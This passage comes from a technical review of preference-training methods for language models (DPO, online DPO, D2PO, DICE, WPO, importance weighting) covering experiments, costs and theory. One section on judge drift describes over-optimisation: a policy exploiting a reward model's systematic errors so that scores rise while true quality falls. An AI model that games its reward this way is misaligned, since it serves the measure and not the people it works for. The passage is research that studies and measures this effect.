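Sun and colleagues also propose a way to choose the data. The developer samples responses from the current model, has the judge compare them with the existing dataset's responses, and trains on whichever source wins more often. The check used 2,000 prompts and took about 3% of the computation for one pass of DPO. It picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases, covering the five models at three points in training each, though some of the differences were tiny. The one failure was with Zephyr after it had already trained on its own samples. Its responses won 58% of comparisons, but training on UltraFeedback still improved it more.

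The rule amounts to choosing the source with the better responses. The supposed stage therefore depends on the dataset and the judge as well as the model, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. The same model could be in the first stage relative to an excellent dataset and in the second relative to a poor one.

Results with the SLiC loss were mostly similar, with one serious exception. After a round on UltraFeedback, training Llama on its own samples lowered its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%, although those samples were the better choice under the rule. With DPO, the same sequence raised the win rate to 40.6%.

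### Why RSO gained where strong-policy pairs failed

RSO improved results by moving the pairs towards the optimal policy. When Tang and colleagues moved them towards a much better policy, the base policy learned almost nothing. Differences in models or tasks can't easily explain the conflict, because both groups trained 770-million-parameter T5 policies on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpful dialogues. RSO's filter also added only a few points over ordinary base-policy samples, which makes the conflict milder.

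The most convincing difference is that RSO's pairs still consist of the base policy's own samples. The algorithm keeps 8 responses out of 64. If a response has probability $p$ on each draw, the pool contains $64p$ copies of it on average, and the kept set can contain no more than that. A randomly chosen kept response therefore has a probability of at most

$$\frac{64p}{8}=8p.$$

However strict the filter, it can't make any response more than eight times as common as it was among the draws, so the KL divergence from the sampling distribution can't exceed $\log 8$, or about 2.1. This limit doesn't apply to four thousand updates of online training, so the strong policy may regularly write responses that the base policy would not produce in a million attempts.

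Tang and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their pairs worked when at least one response was close to the base policy. But they did not train on filtered base-policy samples, and Liu and colleagues did not train on samples from a much stronger policy, so neither group tested the explanation directly. Tang and colleagues also did not try pairs with both responses from step 800 or from an earlier checkpoint, so it is unclear how quickly the benefit fades with distance.

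Distance from the base policy can't be the whole explanation. UltraFeedback's responses came from other models, yet they helped Zephyr more than its own samples did, and delta learning improved Tülu with pairs from two Qwen models. Those pairs may have contained broad lessons that comparisons between two strong responses leave out. The base policy may also have been learning to avoid responses better than its own, a possibility Geng and colleagues raised about Tülu. RSO's rejected responses are also fairly good, but the base policy can already write them. No controlled experiment has tested either idea in Tang and colleagues' setting.

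The evidence is mostly against contrast within pairs as the explanation. RSO still gained even though filtering tends to make the two responses in its pairs more alike. The pairs from steps 800 and 4,000 failed despite their large contrast. Pan and colleagues found only small benefits from a wider gap when the preferred responses stayed the same. Tang and colleagues' failed datasets lacked a particular contrast, between the base policy's usual responses and better ones.

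Different judges are an unlikely cause too. PaLM 2-L and human raters also favoured RSO, so its advantage did not depend on its own reward model. Tang and colleagues used the same golden model to label the strong pairs and grade the results, which, if anything, should have favoured those pairs. Their win rates were low partly because they compared their models with a strong policy, whereas Liu and colleagues used reference texts. This affects the size of the win rates but not the ranking of Tang and colleagues' datasets, because the models trained on them were all compared with the same policy.

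The loss may have contributed to the result, since IPO pushes harder than DPO on near-ties, and two samples from one strong policy are often nearly tied. RSO did best with the logistic and hinge losses. Tang and colleagues expected their findings to apply to DPO, but they did not repeat the strong-policy experiment with DPO.

A single experiment could separate several of these explanations. A developer would filter the base policy's samples until their average golden score matched that of step-800 samples, then train the base policy on each set with the same loss and judge. If the filtered samples worked better, closeness would be the likely reason, because the quality would be equal. If both sets worked equally well, the problem with the strong pairs would more likely be their distance from the base policy or the comparisons they left out. Adding pairs of base-policy and step-4,000 responses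 would then help distinguish these two causes.

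## Can reward models, reweighting or repeated rounds replace fresh labels?

Sampling new responses from the current policy is easy, but having people compare them is expensive. Some methods therefore sample new responses and use a model to judge them, while others keep the old labels and give more weight to pairs that resemble the current policy's output.

### A judge inside the training loop

Online DPO changes only the source of the pairs. At each step, the developer samples two responses to a prompt from the current policy, a judge picks the better one, and the policy takes a gradient step on that pair. In Winata and colleagues' objective, both responses come from a copy of the policy that is held constant when computing the gradient, so the gradient doesn't include the update's effect on which pairs will appear next. The same loop works with the IPO and hinge losses.

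Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, used a prompted language model as the judge. In their human evaluations on several tasks, this beat both offline DPO-style training and RLHF. A developer can also change what the judge rewards by editing its instructions. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) argues that a judge that returns only a binary choice gives narrow and clear wins the same label, and proposes using numerical rewards from the judge instead.

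A reward model trained once on existing labels can also replace fresh labels. RSO applies its reward model to base-policy samples before training, whereas online DPO uses one throughout training. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) compared the options on four tasks where a program computes the true reward. Every method had the same 50,000 labelled pairs, and the policies were small (125 million to 1.3 billion parameters). The table gives the final true reward.

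| Task | What earns reward | DPO on the labelled pairs | PPO with a reward model | Online DPO with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Nouns | Different nouns in a 50-token response | 12 | 24.9 | 33.2 |
| Word Collector | Words from a list of 30 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Contrastive Distillation | Text more probable under a larger model than a smaller one | 0.08 | −0.20 | 0.22 |
| Math Expressions | Working that matches the correct steps | −17.1 | −13.2 | −3.5 |

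Online DPO came first on every task, although its reward model had learned from the same labels as ordinary DPO.

### Where could the improvement come from?

The main objection to a fixed judge is that no new human information enters the process. The reward model is a function of the original labels $D$, so any label it gives to a new sample is too, apart from the randomness of sampling and training. In the notation of information theory, with $r^*$ as the true reward,

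$$I(r^*;\,\text{new labels}\mid D)=0.$$

Labelling more pairs with a reward model can't add information about human preferences that was missing from the original labels. If the annotators never saw a response with an invented source, the reward model's scores for such responses are extrapolations.

The equation does not hold when the judge has knowledge from elsewhere. A strong language model has knowledge from its own training, and even a reward model usually starts from a pretrained network. The policy may then simply be learning from a better model. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* attributes nearly all the gains from the feedback stage to the common practice of using a weaker model to write the fine-tuning examples than the one that judges the responses.

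Singhal and colleagues offer a reply that also applies to a judge with no outside knowledge. They suggest that, when labels are scarce, a model can learn to assess responses more easily than to write them. In Word Collector, a judge needs to learn which words raise the score, while the policy must also fit as many of those words as possible into a short passage. A few thousand labels may be enough to teach the judge, which can then label any number of the policy's own samples for it to train on. In this account, the new labels add no information, but they help the policy use information that DPO had failed to extract.

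Tang and colleagues provide some direct evidence. Their proxy preference model reached 70% to 90% accuracy on its training pairs, while policies of the same size trained offline peaked at about 70% when used as classifiers. The proxy was also more accurate on the new pairs that online training produced. They suspect that the task is harder for a policy because it must classify through the likelihoods of two whole responses. But the proxy also received both responses together, an advantage that a reward model scoring one response at a time would lack, so the comparison does not isolate the difference between judging and generating.

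### How the judge loses accuracy

The proxy became less accurate on those new pairs as the policy moved away from the proxy's training data. Singhal and colleagues saw a steeper decline. On most of their tasks, a fixed reward model became less accurate on the current policy's samples, and at some points it agreed with the true reward only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

If a judge's errors are random, they mainly slow training. When the judge's accuracy is $a$, the average first update on a pair is $2a-1$ times what it would be with perfect labels. That is 80% at an accuracy of 0.9, 40% at 0.7 and zero at 0.5.

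Systematic errors are worse because they pull the policy in a particular direction. Suppose the reward model overrates one kind of response by 0.5. At $\beta=0.1$, this multiplies the odds of such responses under the optimal policy by $e^{5}$, or about 148, relative to the optimal policy under the true reward. The policy then generates more of them, so the reward model scores more of the responses it overrates.

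This feedback is one cause of over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after true quality has started to fall. Over-optimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Tang and colleagues think the proxy's declining accuracy partly explains the fall in quality they saw late in online training. There must be other causes, because their offline runs used no proxy and still over-optimised. A finite set of labelled pairs is also an imperfect measure of quality.

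More labels of the old kind would not necessarily help. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat over-optimisation as a problem of distribution shift. The reward model learns from the base policy's samples but then has to score those of a policy that keeps moving away from it. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the reward model that best fits human preferences on base-policy samples, and $\theta^*$ the one that fits best on samples from the current policy $\pi_t$. Then

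$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_t}(\theta^\circ)\;\ge\;\mathcal{L}_{\pi_t}(\theta^*),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\pi_t}$ is the expected error on the current policy's pairs. If the network can't represent human judgement exactly, the gap can persist even with unlimited labels on base-policy samples.

### Spending a small label budget on the judge

D2PO, which stands for discriminator-guided DPO, keeps the judge up to date with a small supply of new labels. Singhal and colleagues call labels from people or another trusted source "gold" and those from the reward model "silver". After training an initial policy and reward model on existing labels, the algorithm repeats these steps:

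1. Sample pairs of responses from the current policy.
2. Let the reward model choose the winner of each pair, and update the policy on the results with DPO.
3. At regular intervals, select a few of the recent pairs for gold labelling, either at random or by taking those with the smallest gap in reward-model score.
4. Update the reward model on the gold labels, and the policy as well.

The reward model never trains on silver labels, so its mistakes don't feed back into it. In three of the four artificial tasks, the policy received 16 silver labels for every gold label collected during training, and in Contrastive Distillation it received 32.

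On Word Collector, D2PO needed 100 new gold labels to reach a reward that took 300 when the policy trained on gold labels alone. It also did better on Contrastive Distillation and reached the maximum sooner on Unique Nouns, but showed no clear advantage on Math Expressions. The accuracy of D2PO's reward model held steady or improved during training, while a fixed reward model was often less accurate.

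The evidence on realistic text is weaker. With UltraFeedback prompts and 500 new GPT-4 labels, which cost $60 per run, D2PO achieved a higher reward than the alternatives. When another reward model supplied the gold labels, updating the judge helped less than it had on the artificial tasks. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 showed no consistent pattern. D2PO can get more out of a limited number of fresh labels, but it still needs some.

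### Letting the policy rank its own responses

After a round of DPO, the developer already has a judge, because the policy's implicit reward can score any response. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, use it to build new training data. Their method, DICE, starts from a DPO-trained model and works as follows in each round:

1. Sample 16 responses per prompt from the current policy.
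2. Score each one by its implicit reward minus a penalty proportional to its length.
3. Pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.
4. Mix these pairs with some of the original labelled pairs.
5. Train with DPO, using the current policy as both the starting point and the reference.

The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two models that had already been through DPO on UltraFeedback.

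| Source of labels | Zephyr: start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama 3 8B: start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs again | 12.7% | 13.4% | 5.0% | 18.2% | 20.2% | 21.0% |
| Policy prompted to act as judge | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% |
| Implicit reward (DICE) | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% |

It is puzzling that this works at all, since the model is being trained towards preferences it already holds. A calculation shows what would happen in the ideal case. Let $\pi_0$ be the original reference and $\hat r$ the implicit reward after the first round of DPO, so that $\pi_1\propto\pi_0\exp(\hat r/\beta)$. The next round uses $\pi_1$ as the reference and $\hat r$ as the reward. If the labels follow Bradley-Terry and training reaches the optimum, the result is

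$$\pi_2\;\propto\;\pi_1\exp(\hat r/\beta)\;\propto\;\pi_0\exp(2\hat r/\beta).$$

That is the policy the first round would have produced with half the KL penalty. Self-labelling therefore moves the policy further in the same direction. This can help if the first round stopped too early or penalised change too heavily. Training on the model's own samples may also help it generalise.

Some of DICE's improvement comes from a length penalty that the developer adds. Without it, the winning responses in the first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. The penalty, tuned to make the lengths as equal as possible, reduced the difference to 21 characters. When Zephyr trained only on its own new pairs, it reached 18.9% with the penalty. Without it, Zephyr reached 13.3%, barely above its starting point.

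On 500 pairs of Zephyr's own responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time. A separate reward model trained on the same preference data agreed 62.4% of the time, and one trained on 555,000 pairs agreed 65.6% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so only the implicit reward's lead over the first reward model is clearly larger than chance. The result still conflicts with Tang and colleagues' finding that policies are worse classifiers than preference models. The two experiments used different models, losses and judges, so neither result can be assumed to hold in a new setting.

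Singhal and colleagues' results suggest that letting the judge learn from its own labels is the bigger risk. In D2PO, a separate DPO-trained judge worked about as well as a reward model. When the policy in training judged its own samples, it failed to converge on Unique Nouns and Math Expressions and did poorly on Word Collector. This self-judging policy did best on Contrastive Distillation, where the true reward is a difference of log-probabilities, much like an implicit reward.

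DICE mixes in original labels partly to guard against such drift, and an even mixture worked best for Zephyr. But Chen, Liu and colleagues found that improvement did not continue beyond three rounds. *SAIL* (2026) describes the approach as particularly appealing for image-generating diffusion models, because good preference data are harder to collect for images than for text.

### Reweighting the old pairs

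A developer can also follow the policy without sampling anything. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, start from a thought experiment. Suppose the developer samples pairs from the current policy and keeps only those that already have a label in the dataset. Each labelled pair would then appear in proportion to the probability that the policy writes both of its responses. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) builds that proportion into the loss:

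$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\log\sigma(\beta h_\theta)\big],\qquad w(x,y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The weights change as the policy does, but no gradient flows through them.

Suppose the current policy gives the tokens of a 100-token preferred response a geometric mean probability of 0.60, and those of a 100-token rejected response 0.50. The pair's raw weight is $0.60^{100}\times0.50^{100}$, or about $5\times10^{-53}$. A second pair of the same length with means of 0.61 and 0.51 would get 38 times as much weight, although the average token probabilities are almost the same.

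Zhou and colleagues therefore use the geometric means themselves, which gives the first pair a weight of $0.60\times0.50=0.30$. Because a policy is more confident on some prompts than on others, they also divide each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled at that position, $\sum_v\pi_\theta(v)^2$. If this divisor has a geometric mean of 0.625 for both responses, their weights become 0.96 and 0.80, and the pair's weight is 0.77. With the same divisor, a pair from an unfamiliar model, with a geometric mean of 0.30 for each response, would get a weight of 0.23.

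Training on UltraFeedback with these weights gave a higher length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than DPO, averaged over five runs. The rate rose from 20.6% to 24.4% for a Mistral model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Without the correction for confidence, the Mistral model reached 22.0%.

Weighting by the rejected response alone generally worked about as well as weighting by both, while weighting by the preferred response alone usually did worse than plain DPO. This fits Pan and colleagues' experiment, in which a small share of on-policy rejected responses helped. The mistakes that the policy is still likely to make give DPO the most to correct.

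Training on fresh responses still improved results more than weighting did. Zhou and colleagues built another dataset from the policy's own samples and GPT-4 Turbo's responses, and used GPT-4 Turbo to label it. Plain DPO on this dataset scored 37.9% for Mistral and 44.2% for Llama on AlpacaEval 2. That benchmark also uses GPT-4 Turbo as its judge, which may exaggerate the advantage, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that weighting does not close the gap to on-policy training.

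Ackermann and colleagues found smaller effects when they used WPO as a baseline. Across six combinations of model and task, WPO's win rate ranged from 3.1 points below DPO's to 3.3 points above. Their pairs came from the base policy, so there was less mismatch for the weights to correct. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out that WPO keeps DPO's relative objective, so both responses in a pair can still become less likely.

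### Why exact importance weights fail on long responses

WPO's weights are only an approximation. To make an average over old pairs equal the average over current-policy pairs, a developer needs importance weights, which divide by the probability that the original source would write the same responses:

$$w(x,y_w,y_l)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

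This version assumes that the base policy generated both responses. The probability of the label cancels because people's preference between two responses does not depend on what generated them. Ackermann and colleagues show that WPO, which leaves out the denominator, is correct only if a uniform policy generated the data. Otherwise, it gives too much weight to the responses that the original source was most likely to generate.

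The exact weights are very unstable for long responses. In the example, suppose the base policy's average token probabilities were 0.50 for the preferred response and 0.55 for the rejected one. The importance weight is

$$\left(\frac{0.60}{0.50}\right)^{100}\left(\frac{0.50}{0.55}\right)^{100}\approx 6{,}000.$$

Small differences per token multiply over the whole response. If the log-ratio varies independently between tokens with standard deviation $s$, the weight of a pair with $L$ tokens in total is roughly log-normal, and $n$ weighted pairs carry about as much information as $n\,e^{-Ls^2}$ unweighted ones. With $s=0.2$, 64,000 pairs of 20-token responses are equivalent to about 13,000 unweighted pairs. If the responses have 100 tokens each, the equivalent falls to about 21, because a handful of pairs hold nearly all the weight.

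Ackermann and colleagues apply importance weights to the reward model and train the policy with reinforcement learning instead of DPO. After each stage, they retrain the reward model on the old labels, weighted towards the current policy, then continue training from that policy. For Pythia 1B on summarisation, three stages achieved a win rate of 73.6%, compared with 62.9% for standard PPO, without new human labels.

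The method raises the weights to the power 0.001 to control the variance, which would turn the 6,000 in the example into 1.009. Weights this close to 1 may not explain much of the gain. Each stage also resets the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy, and in single runs this change alone lifted PPO from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Only weakening the original KL penalty did not match it. The method requires the original model's probability for every response, which developers rarely have for a reused dataset.

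### Buying new labels in rounds

The most direct remedy is to pause training at intervals and collect new judgements. The developer samples responses from the current policy, has people or a trusted model label them, trains on the results and repeats the process. Singhal and colleagues cite the Llama 2 project as an example of collecting preferences partway through training. They add that developers often choose the intermediate steps, data and objectives ad hoc.

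The timing of labels can matter more than their number. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments on the artificial tasks, a policy that received most of its gold labels during training did much better than one that received the same number all at the start. Reusing old labels can also hurt. In DICE's baseline, a second additional round on the original pairs cut Zephyr's win rate from 13.4% to 5.0%, and Chen, Liu and colleagues suspect stale data and overfitting.

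In each new round, the developer must decide how many of the pairs should come from the current policy, and whether to keep the original reference model or replace it with a newer one. These choices can have large effects over many rounds, even if they look harmless in a single round.

### When repeated training oscillates or collapses

Chen, He and colleagues study these choices with a simplified model of repeated IPO. In round $t$, a share $\lambda$ of the responses comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source $\pi_0$, so the sampling distribution is $\mu_t=\lambda\pi_t+(1-\lambda)\pi_0$. The reference is a blend of the current policy and the original reference, with $\alpha$ setting the current policy's share. If each round reaches its optimum, the next policy is

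$$\pi_{t+1}(i)\;\propto\;\pi_t(i)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)^{1-\alpha}\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_j\mu_t(j)P_{ij}\Big).$$

With $\alpha=0$ the reference never changes, and with $\alpha=1$ each round starts afresh from the latest policy.

Oscillation can arise when preferences form a cycle. In the earlier example, two-thirds of judges prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If X becomes common, most responses compete against X, so Z gains. Once Z is common, Y gains, and then X again. For a cycle in which each response beats the next with probability $\tfrac12+a$, with a uniform original reference and fixed source, Chen, He and colleagues prove that the policy keeps oscillating if

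$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2}>1.$$

Here $a=1/6$. The table applies the condition at $\beta=0.1$, starting close to equal probabilities.

| Current policy's share of the reference ($\alpha$) | Current policy's share of the samples ($\lambda$) | Left-hand side | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.93 | Settles |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.18 | Oscillates |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.48 | Settles |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.23 | Oscillates |

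If the reference always moves with the policy, any amount of on-policy sampling makes such a cycle unstable.

When preferences have a consistent order, the danger is that the policy collapses onto a few responses. Suppose two responses are equally likely at first, and judges prefer the better one 60% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, one round of IPO raises the better response's log-odds by 1, which brings its probability to 73%. With a fixed reference, later rounds don't change this. If the reference moves fully with the policy, each round adds another 1 to the log-odds, so the probability reaches 95% after three rounds and 99.3% after five. With $\alpha=0.5$, the probability levels off at 88%.

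Chen, He and colleagues prove that this happens generally for strongly transitive preferences, under a mild strictness condition. The policy eventually puts all its probability on the top response when $\alpha=1$. When $\alpha<1$, it keeps some variety, but less as $\lambda/\big(\beta(1-\alpha)\big)$ grows. Starting from a more diverse reference does not prevent the concentration.

They also give a condition that guarantees convergence to a single policy from any starting point and for any preferences:

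$$\alpha+\frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\big\|P-\tfrac12\big\|_2<1.$$

The norm measures how far the preference probabilities are from even odds. For the cycle of X, Y and Z it is about 0.29, so at $\beta=0.1$ the condition becomes $\alpha+1.44\lambda<1$. A reference share of 0.25 with half the samples on-policy satisfies it. Some settings that violate the condition also settle. A developer who plans many rounds should anchor the reference to a fixed model, mix in off-policy pairs, or use a stronger KL penalty.

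Simulations on preferences built from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, showed the same patterns. Chen, He and colleagues constructed 118 cyclic and 4,924 strongly transitive sets of preferences over four responses and ran 3,000 rounds on each. Increasing either $\alpha$ or $\lambda/\beta$ made oscillations larger on average and final policies less varied. They created the cycles partly by judging different pairs on different qualities, so the simulations don't show how common cycles are in ordinary labels. The simulations also used the exact optimum in each round, which a trained language model would not reach. A parallel analysis of DPO gives the same qualitative results.

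DICE resets its reference to the latest policy every round, as does Ackermann and colleagues' method. This speeds up progress over two or three rounds but carries the greatest risk of collapse over many rounds.

### What each option costs

The table compares the methods over one pass through 10,000 prompts, with one training pair per prompt unless the method needs more. It uses the earlier estimates of 10 to 70 cents for a human label and 0.1 to 1 cent for a label from a language model. Singhal and colleagues paid about 12 cents per GPT-4 label, so the price depends heavily on which model does the labelling.

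| Option | New responses | New labels from people or an outside model | Other main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse existing pairs | None | None | None |
| Reweight them with WPO | None | None | Almost none |
| Label base-policy samples once, 8 per prompt | 80,000 | None | Training a reward model and scoring every response |
| RSO, 64 per prompt | 640,000 | None | Training a reward model and 670,000 comparisons |
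| Implicit reward, 16 per prompt | 160,000 | None | Scoring every response under two policies |
| Importance-weighted reward model with PPO | 10,000 | None | Retraining the reward model at each stage |
| Online DPO, fixed reward model | 20,000 | None | Sampling and scoring during training |
| Online DPO, language-model judge | 20,000 | 10,000, for $10 to $100 | Sampling during training |
| D2PO, one human label per 16 silver labels | 20,000 | 625, for about $60 to $440 | Sampling, scoring and updating the reward model |
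| Human labels for every new pair | 20,000 | 10,000, for $1,000 to $7,000 | Three to five weeks of annotation |

At the same annotation speed, D2PO's 625 labels would take about two days. Spreading the 10,000 human labels over several rounds costs the same, but training has to pause while each new batch is labelled.
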